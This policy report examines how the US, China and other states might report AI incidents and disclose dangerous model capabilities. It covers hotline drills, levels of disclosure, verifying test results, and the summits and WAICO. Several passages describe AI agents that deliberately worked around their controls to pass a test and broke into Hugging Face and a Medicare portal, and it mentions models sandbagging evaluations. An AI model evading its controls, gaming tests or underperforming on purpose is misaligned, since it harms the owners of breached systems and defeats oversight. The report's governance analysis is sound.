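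However, the paper defines loss of control very narrowly, as only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That excludes the OpenAI incident, because the company could end its agents' runs once it noticed them. The agents also don't fit either category well. They worked around their controls on purpose, but apparently to pass a test rather than to escape human authority. A channel limited to incidents that met Gruetzemacher's definition would have had nothing to report in 2026, and its staff would have had no practice when they needed it.

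### Drills and reviews

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments can't improvise everything in an AI crisis and should prepare tools for particular situations. For example, they could draft messages in advance and practise using them. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. An AI channel could start with a daily test that a person has to answer, sent at irregular times so that both sides learn whether anyone is on duty during holidays.

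Joint exercises would test the definitions. The two offices could each apply the reporting criteria to the same ten invented incidents, without consulting each other, and then compare results. If the US office discards a case that the Chinese office would escalate, they have found a dangerous gap with very little effort. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, suggests grouping the topics of the US–China dialogue into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The exercises could include cases from each group.

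A good exercise would also include mistakes and setbacks. In one scenario, the first message names the wrong company and the sender has to correct it the next day. In another, the American developer refuses to hand over its logs, or a journalist publishes the story before the notice arrives. Officials who have seen an honest counterpart send a wrong message in a drill may be slower to assume that a wrong message in a real incident is a lie.

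After a real incident, the two sides could review it together, as Godek and Elmgren propose. They could borrow from the international standards for air accidents, under which investigators study near misses as well as crashes, to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. Reviewers of an AI incident could likewise examine why the warning took so long and leave compensation to other officials. They would need the developer's cooperation, since neither government is likely to know why an agent left its test environment. An American company might reasonably refuse to explain its security to Chinese officials. CAISI could then question the company and share only the conclusions, but Chinese officials would have to decide how far to trust those conclusions.

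## Proposals for disclosing dangerous capabilities

Governments would use an incident channel after an AI system had caused trouble. If they also told each other what new models can do, they could fix their software or watch for attacks beforehand. How much advantage a state gave up would depend on what it revealed.

### Six levels of disclosure

A state could disclose six kinds of information about its developers' models, listed here roughly from least to most revealing.

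| Disclosure | What the rival learns | What it could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | How developers look for dangerous capabilities | Techniques that improve its own models |
| Risk categories | Which dangers the other side takes seriously | Little, apart from clues to what the other side fears |
| A threshold crossed | That an ability now exists, and who has it | A goal for its own developers, and a reason to steal the model |
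| Test results | How well the model performs, and at what | Weaknesses in the systems that the model attacked |
| Access for outside testers | How the model responds to tasks the rival chooses | Answers on which to train its own models |
| The model itself | Nearly everything | The full capability, with the safeguards removed |

The order is only rough, because testing methods include both harmless routines, such as how often to test, and techniques for eliciting a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This helps testers, but it also makes models better at many tasks, and developers have built it into some of their products. A rival could copy a new technique like this at once, so it might gain more from a testing method than from a test score.

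A notice that a model has crossed a threshold also depends on the first two levels. If Beijing said that a Chinese model had reached "level 3 in biology", American officials would learn little unless they knew what level 3 meant and how the developer had tested for it. The two governments could agree on categories and basic testing methods first, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular model.

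### What the Astra warning told other governments

OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra were disclosures at the third level, although they came from a company and were public. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

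OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later. A foreign government that followed the news had nearly four weeks between the first warning and the release. The government learned that software could now do work that had needed skilled hackers, which was reason enough to install overdue security updates and watch its networks more closely. But the rating doesn't identify which products contain flaws, or show how long an attack takes or what it costs.

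Other states could also use the warning against the United States. Their developers now had a goal they knew was achievable, and their spies knew which model was worth stealing. It would have been harder for these states to check the claim. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes safeguards that can stop suspicious tasks, and sometimes legitimate ones, so a foreign tester with the ordinary version would see only part of what the model can do.

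Beijing may have interpreted the warning as information about American military power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, even though a company had built it.

A private notice from Washington at the same time would have added little. A notice would be more useful if it came earlier or covered a model that no company planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked Astra's possible rating and the Hugging Face intrusion to the need for stronger safeguards throughout training. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a notice sent only at release would come too late for that kind of accident. Washington could also disclose whether its own agencies were using the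 unrestricted model, although it would be least willing to share this information, which Beijing would probably want most.

### What American and Chinese developers publish

American developers mainly publish two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them, and a system card reports what the company found in a particular model.

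The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most developers' frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. In 2025 several developers added sections on manipulation or models that copy themselves. But the frameworks set different thresholds and testing schedules, and some provide for deleting a dangerous model while others only provide for pausing its development. A foreign government therefore can't assume that one company's top level means the same as another's.

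OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's framework 75% for reporting risks publicly, but only 53% for transparency overall. The promise applies to "major deployments", so OpenAI need not publish anything about a model it uses only internally. It may also redact results to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

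OpenAI disclosed a good deal about Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, put the Critical rating first in its list of things to know. OpenAI (2026) also published a system card, and on 29 September added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. Such updates matter because new tools can make a model more dangerous after its release.

In China, research institutes and standards bodies have published much of the comparable material. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, issued version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework on 19 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). On 14 September the standards committee TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The Shanghai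 laboratory also tested Chinese and American models in 2025 for dangers such as hacking and self-copying, and published results reporting that none had crossed its "red lines".

Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a research institute under the industry ministry, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But no Chinese developer is known to have announced that its model had crossed a threshold like Critical. A foreign government can't tell from this alone whether Chinese models are less capable, or whether their developers test them less thoroughly or keep worrying results to themselves.

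Institutes that test several companies' models could make it easier for governments to exchange information about dangerous capabilities, because these institutes have less reason than a company to hide a bad result. The Shanghai laboratory is not neutral, however, since the state backs it and it builds its own models.

### Technical work that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues assess four risks of rivals cooperating on AI safety, across four areas of research. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's networks could require detailed knowledge of those networks.

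| Area | Why it might suit rivals | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Both sides can limit the check to claims they already know about | A partner plants a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A state promotes rules that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software | Each side can interpret the other's results | The same tools or computers help to build stronger models |
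| Evaluations | Testers can build on each other's work, including in other languages | Testers reveal elicitation techniques or national-security knowledge |

They find the first two areas less challenging, though they don't think rivals should avoid the others. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. They also see less risk in tests for false or biased answers than in tests of hacking ability.

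They also suggest that rivals could test the systems that monitor and control AI models, instead of the models themselves. This suits the accidents of 2026 particularly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past OpenAI's controls, and a Chinese laboratory could learn from that failure without learning how to build a model that is better at hacking. It might also learn how to get past the same controls, so OpenAI would want to repair them before sharing the details.

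MacCarthy and Schonander would start with more sensitive information. They want American and Chinese specialists to exchange testing protocols and techniques for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Their short list of risks includes cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable answers that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would bargain or make its own precautions depend on the other's. The Straits Times reported that Bessent plans to exchange testing practices, which seems similar.

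These proposals conflict with the paper's ranking less than they seem to, because officials can discuss procedure without sharing technique. They could discuss when to test a model, who must see the results and what to do if it fails. They could also compare rules for switching off safeguards during a test, which OpenAI had partly done before the Hugging Face intrusion. They wouldn't need to share the instructions or software that get the best hacking performance out of a model.

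Such an exchange would require little of either government, but it would also give neither much assurance. Officials from either country could describe an excellent test that none of their own companies use. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this weakness for now and would postpone red lines and limits on release until trust has grown.

They would also keep access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and as of July Washington allowed only approved American users to use the model's successor, Mythos 5. For now, these restrictions rule out the last two levels of disclosure for the most capable closed models.

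### Checking a test result

The United States could tell China how a new American model did on a test of hacking ability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with this kind of disclosure: confirming that the company tested the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and ensuring that the test measures what the model can really do.

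A hash, the short code suggested earlier for showing that nobody had edited a log, would help with the first. If the model in the test and the model in use have the same hash, they are the same model. To stop the company computing the hash from a different file, Scher and Thiergart would use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip would compute and sign the hash. But developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless change produces a new hash. A secure record of every change could show that the two versions were nearly the same.

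The protected chip could also keep each side's secrets from the other. China's test questions and the American model would enter in encrypted form, and only "pass" or "fail" would come out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, point out that such a short result leaves little room to smuggle out secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of hardware for confidential tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

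That pilot involved willing partners, whereas a rival government might attack the chip itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security component. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing four million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices could avoid some of this expense, but engineers still have to build many of them and test whether a determined state could fool them.

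Measuring a model's real ability is more a scientific problem than a security problem. Testers may not know the best way to elicit an ability. A developer may also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule out sandbagging in sufficiently advanced models.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
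|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its own results | Available now | Gives very little assurance |
| The rival repeats tests on a released model | Available now if the rival can use it | Safeguards may hide some abilities |
| Inspectors watch the tests | Needs permission more than new technology | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Governments protect whistleblowers and allow staff interviews | Less than a year | Depends on whether staff tell the truth |
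| Secure chips compare hashes | Early versions exist; Scher and Thiergart estimated one to four years | A state may break into the chips |
| Separate devices monitor AI chips | Needs research and manufacturing | Nobody has tested them enough against a hostile state |
| Testers prove that a model did its best | Unsolved research problem | May be impossible |

These weaknesses matter less when a state wants to warn its rival about a dangerous capability than when it wants to deny having one, because a warning needs much less verification. A developer can prove that its model finds software flaws by having it find one in a program that the other side has prepared. It can't prove in the same way that the model is unable to help make a biological weapon, because a better tester might later get it to do so.

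A cheating state would also look for the weakest check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a swapped model, an 80% chance of catching false results, and a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. As Baker and colleagues explain, the state will choose the secret data centre, so the system has only about a 30% chance of catching it.

### What a state can show on its own

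If a state can't fully prove what its models can do, it can still try to show that it won't misuse them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, and it wouldn't require an agreement with China.

Some of the suggestions are fairly practical. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how their models should behave, and Congress could take more control over decisions to use force. A more speculative idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The United States could use them remotely but would lose them if it broke its promise.

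An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one while it waited for its models to improve. It would also spend money on reassurance, because it would have even more to gain from the delay. A penalty for breaking the promise is better, but the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking it, which could be enormous if AI gave one country overwhelming power. The officials who made the promise might also leave office or change their minds.

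Patell and Guest answer that rivals are uncertain about American power and intentions, so modest reassurance may be enough. Suppose, for example, that Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI can give any country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 6%. If Chinese leaders would risk a preventive attack at anything above 5%, a promise that lowers the chance of a threat from 40% to 30% would be enough to bring the total below that threshold, to 4.5%.

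Disclosing a capability could undo this. If Washington proved that a new model had military uses that Beijing had doubted, the first figure might rise from 30% to 60%, and the total would reach 9% even with the promise. Patell and Guest see a similar problem in some of their proposals, since new rules for secret AI weapons could suggest that such weapons were close.

### The case for keeping quiet

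Disclosure can help a rival build better models, especially when it includes access to a model. Access allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Bessent told a House committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This is a good reason not to give a rival's testers unrestricted use of a model, but a much weaker reason to withhold notice that a model has crossed a threshold, because the notice contains no answers to train on. The rival still learns that the capability is achievable, but it will learn that anyway if the developer is about to announce the model.

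Test results can also reveal targets, such as a brand of industrial controller that the model broke into. As with an incident notice, the sender could hold back the details until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. Disclosing where a model runs could help a rival attack the data centre, but Baker and colleagues point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

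The most alarming objection is that disclosure invites sabotage. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to disable its project, by means ranging from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a frightened rival could use an honest announcement of a breakthrough to decide when to attack. Secret sabotage would also be dangerous because a state whose training run failed might be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

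The risk that disclosure will provoke sabotage depends on what the model can do. A rival might attack to prevent permanent domination, but it has little reason to start a conflict over a model that finds software flaws, especially if it expects to have one soon. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country overwhelming power. They also report that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end. The risk of sabotage is therefore a reason to be cautious about announcing a decisive military breakthrough, but not a reason to hide a rating like Astra's.

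Secrecy is also risky, because a government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" strengthened the case for building more American missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. A Chinese government that knows nothing about secret American models could similarly overestimate them and cut safety testing to catch up.

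But disclosure calms a rival only if the truth is less frightening than what the rival imagined. The Soviet Union could have eased American fears by revealing how few missiles it had, but it would have lost a useful bluff. If a state has a real and alarming lead, the truth may confirm its rival's fears. That state would do better to combine disclosure with something that limits the danger, such as a restriction on who can use the model or advice on how to defend against it.

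Secret models are the hardest gap to close. The public promises of American companies don't bind intelligence agencies or armed forces, and China could also disclose one model and hide another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments track AI chips so that nobody can run a secret project. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Such monitoring might be justified to stop superintelligence, which is their aim, but it is far too intrusive for an exchange of test results, and they accept that it could leak sensitive information.

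Even so, a partial disclosure is useful. Criminals are more likely to obtain a widely used commercial model than a secret military one, so a warning about the commercial model still helps defenders. But the recipient shouldn't treat the disclosure as a full list of the other side's capabilities.

### Models that anyone can test

Open-weight models need much less disclosure, because other governments can download and test them directly. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Chinese institutes can test American open-weight models in the same way, but not Astra or Mythos.

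Each government could therefore see a formal exchange as unfair. Washington would be giving up information about closed models that it believes are ahead of China's. Beijing could reply that Chinese companies had already made the most revealing disclosure by releasing their models to everyone.

Patell and Guest point out that users with access to a model's parameters can remove its safeguards cheaply, so a foreign tester should measure how dangerous the model could become as well as how dangerous it is as published. OpenAI's researchers tried this in 2025 with the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the paper on these tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

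Testing a published model does not show whether the developer has a stronger unpublished one, and nobody can recall the published model if the results are bad. A notice before publication would be more useful than a report afterwards. For example, a developer could tell its government 30 days before publishing a model with strong hacking abilities, and the government could pass the warning to its rival. Both governments would then have time to secure important systems.

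Neither government seems likely to accept a rule that restricts open models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent told the House committee he too wants more open models. A duty to give notice would still let developers publish whatever they liked. They might resist even this duty, because they compete to release models quickly and a month's notice could also reach their competitors.

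## AI commitments among many states

Anyone in the world can download an open-weight model, and a runaway agent can break into a website in any country. A channel between the United States and China therefore leaves out most of the countries that could be harmed. Governments have also tried to agree on AI in larger groups. Since 2023 they have held four main summits, endorsed declarations on military AI, set up two United Nations bodies and, at China's initiative, founded an organisation in Shanghai. None of these efforts has required states to tell one another what a model can do or to report an accident.

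### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration, as quoted by GCSP, called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Each later host brought different priorities, and the signatories changed every time.

| Summit | United States signed? | China signed? | Closest wording to a duty to disclose or report |
|---|---|---|---|
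| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Encourages developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Lists steps that governments "may" take, such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None |

The Seoul summit came closest to a multilateral commitment on capability transparency and incident management. Ten governments and the European Union signed a statement on the science of AI safety, which mentions sharing information about models' "capabilities, limitations, and risks" and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". But the word "may" makes all of this optional, and the signatories were the United States and its partners. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, also voluntarily committed to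 share with trusted parties, such as their home governments, some details that they could not publish. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) cites research that found AI companies followed through on voluntary commitments only about 52% of the time.

The Seoul statement led to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists Australia among the network's founders. Membership did not help when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, because the network exists to compare testing methods, not to pass on warnings.

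France, the host of the Paris summit, wanted to talk more about investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and deals largely with access to AI and economic growth. The United States signed it in the same week that Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, rejected global governance of AI. The two summit texts that both the United States and China accepted therefore require very little of either country.

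The summits have still been useful. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a common account of the evidence, and several countries set up testing institutes around the same time. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

### Declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, has declined. Both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

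The United States also leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023. Endorsing states say they will test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry this out, but each state decides what is appropriate. A state whose armed drone malfunctioned near a border would have no duty under the declaration to tell its neighbour. About 58 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by the end of the Biden administration, and there has been little public sign of activity since.

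Commitments on AI and nuclear weapons suggest that wording matters as well as the number of states involved. The Seoul text of September 2024, which China did not endorse, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden agreed on human control over just the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have preferred the narrower promise, or it may have preferred to make a promise to one country at a presidential meeting. The Seoul text also covered many other subjects, so the comparison is only weak evidence that two states can reach agreements that sixty cannot.

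### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write a yearly summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can't tell governments what to do about the dangers they describe. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Both bodies cover only civilian AI, and neither can require a government to disclose a test result or answer a question about an accident.

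The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Iran's proposals there included a regional AI academy and a fund for start-ups, which shows that the agenda extends well beyond accidents.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and sees no discussion of a UN treaty. But in September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Jackson reports that they eventually wanted a binding treaty. With about a month left, governments are far from reaching an agreement.

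Outside the UN, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights comes closer to imposing a legal duty. Its parties must exchange useful information on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but only "as appropriate". They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The United States signed it under Biden, but China did not. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

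### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them. More countries followed, including Iran and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

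According to Magliveras, the agreement's purposes include collectively addressing AI risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". But the functions he lists are mostly about development: matching supply with demand among members, training people, aligning standards, sharing best practices and building open-source software. He lists no duty to report incidents or disclose capabilities. The agreement also limits the organisation to civilian AI.

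Such a duty would be consistent with Chinese policy. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good", and its section on safety favours sharing information about threats and building emergency-response mechanisms. WAICO's members could add a similar duty later. Its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision, so no single state, including China, would have a veto.

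By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, reported that the Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's starting date, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, which worries Magliveras because a quorum of three members would be two, and the world organisation would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

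Western governments have stayed out of WAICO. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined at the launch, and The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) reports that Australia did not join either. China has since invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains.

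### 19 November 2026

The declaration from the Shenzhen summit does not mention AI, although the summit gave the great powers a good chance to address it together. Xi, Putin and Trump met there for an hour and a half on 19 November, the first meeting ever between the leaders of the three countries. Their four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, covers UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks".

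Putin spoke afterwards of a common concern about some uses of AI but did not name them or propose measures, according to the Russian news agency Prime. The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In their separate meeting, Xi asked Trump to cooperate more on preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, Key4biz's *Trump* reported.

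The declaration's silence on AI accidents is weak evidence that the three states disagree about them. Washington and Beijing already had their own dialogue, and Russia is not a leading developer, so neither the United States nor China had much need to settle the subject in talks that included Putin. Trump's speech is better evidence, because in it he told other governments what he would refuse. He ruled out American support for a world regulator, but a promise to warn the owner of a hacked computer would not regulate anyone's models. Diplomats who want the United States to join a wider arrangement would do well to describe it as a contact list.

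The planned nuclear dialogue may offer a small opening to include Russia in a discussion of AI that the United States and China have so far had alone. Officials who discuss how a nuclear war might start by mistake will find it hard to avoid the role of AI in early-warning systems.

### The case for starting with two states

An agreement between two governments has fewer objections to overcome than one among many. If each government has a 95% chance of accepting a clause on incident reports and decides independently, two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, but 38 will all accept it only about 14% of the time. Governments influence each other, so the real difference may be smaller. Negotiators can also get more signatures by weakening the clause, which is roughly what happened at the summits.

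The United States and China are also home to most frontier developers. Belfield argued in 2024 that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, because training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money. A warning system limited to American and Chinese companies would have covered every publicly known intrusion by a runaway agent in 2026.

The need for secrecy is perhaps the best argument for limiting commitments to two states. To avoid a crisis, Washington might tell Beijing which safeguard had failed, but it would be much less willing to tell a group that included Russia and Iran. Beijing would be similarly reluctant to tell a group of American allies.

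Speed is a weaker argument for two-state agreements than it seems. After agreeing to talk, Washington and Beijing took almost three years to produce one sentence about a channel, while the IAEA's members wrote a convention in four months after Chernobyl. Two states can move faster than fifty if both want to, but the pace probably depends more on a shared fright than on the number of negotiators.

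### The case for starting wider

The strongest reason to include other states is that AI incidents will harm them too. The Medicare portal belonged to Australia, which has no seat in the US–China dialogue and is not a member of WAICO. Australia could at least question OpenAI's executives. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, Australian officials would have had to ask Beijing for help, with no agreed way to do so.

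An accident can also start in a third state. A criminal in Brazil or a student in Poland may alter a Chinese open-weight model and lose control of it on servers in Singapore. The developer in Hangzhou would not know about it, and neither would the US or Chinese government. Only officials in the third states involved could get the logs or switch off the machines.

KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" at the Shanghai conference where Xi presented WAICO. This argument from legitimacy is convincing for rules that would bind everyone, such as limits on open models, but two governments hardly need other states' permission to communicate directly. Legitimacy would become a problem later if the two wrote definitions that suited themselves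 and then expected everyone else to adopt them.

A wider arrangement might also survive a quarrel better. Beijing could close a bilateral AI channel with a single decision, but leaving a system that its own partners used would be more awkward. If Beijing did leave, the other members could still warn each other.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed one version of the wider approach, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. As GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger, describes it, states would agree on minimum safeguards, ways to respond together and shared definitions of extreme risks. The compact is meant to be light, but minimum safeguards would be hard to agree on while the US government objects to global rules. States could agree on the definitions separately.

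### Opening a bilateral channel to others

The arguments for limiting an agreement to two states mostly concern urgent and secret work, while the arguments for including more states mostly concern who gets warned. The United States and China could therefore keep a private line for sensitive questions and still promise, from the start, to warn any other country if an AI agent from one of their companies has entered computer systems there. These warnings would need only the basic facts. The promise would be easier to include in the original agreement than to add once the two governments are used to excluding everyone else.

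Other states could then join by naming a contact who answers at all hours and promising to send the same kind of notice. In return, they would get the right to ask about an intrusion and receive a reply. Australia's planned reporting law would make it fairly easy for Australia to join. The arrangement would have helped in the Medicare case only if American law had also required OpenAI to tell Washington.

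Naval history suggests that rules agreed between two rivals can spread to other states. Britain signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and several other NATO members soon did the same. They copied rules that the United States and the Soviet Union had already tried, but the first copy came 14 years after the original agreement, and each one had to be negotiated separately. Twenty states would need 190 agreements to warn each other in pairs, but if they all used one central office, each would need only one link.

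Some governments will not want to talk to each other. Washington may be unwilling to call Tehran directly, and Beijing won't treat Taiwan as a state. Taiwan is a likely place for an accident to do harm, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, yet a UN list of governments would leave it out. Computer emergency teams, which handle hacking incidents, already work with their Taiwanese counterparts, so they could pass on a notice without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status.

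### Who could receive the notices

Several existing bodies could do for AI part of what the IAEA does for reactor accidents and WHO for epidemics.

| Possible recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's directory of cyber contacts | More than 100 governments already take part | It is a list of contacts, with nobody to assess a report |
| The network of AI safety institutes | Its staff understand and test models | China is not a member |
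| WAICO | It could reach China, Russia and many developing countries | The United States and its main allies are outside |
| The UN scientific panel | Its members come from all regions | It writes yearly reviews and has no duty officers |
| A neutral country's foreign ministry | It can start small and pass messages on | It may know little about AI |

WAICO's funding would be another difficulty. A body that receives reports about AI companies shouldn't depend on their donations, but according to Magliveras, WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves.

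Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency out of the network of institutes and the summits. It would begin with joint evaluations of models, then develop safeguards, and only later monitor compliance and inspect data centres. States that refused its safeguards could not import the most advanced chips, which gives most countries a strong reason to join. But China might see this restriction as another form of the American chip controls, and it is already trying to make its own chips. Belfield also expects the work to take years or decades, which is too long to wait for a warning system.

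The neutral foreign ministry is the least ambitious choice and has the best precedent. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 states have promised to give notice before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. Austria's foreign ministry collects the notices and distributes them to the other members. It doesn't judge the missiles or inspect anything. China never joined the code, so its participation in an AI version is far from certain, and the United States might suspect that even a small office would grow into a regulator. A fixed mandate to forward notices and keep the contact list current would ease some of that suspicion. The office could use the UN directory to find the right person in each country, and ask the safety institutes for technical help only when the state that sent the notice agreed.
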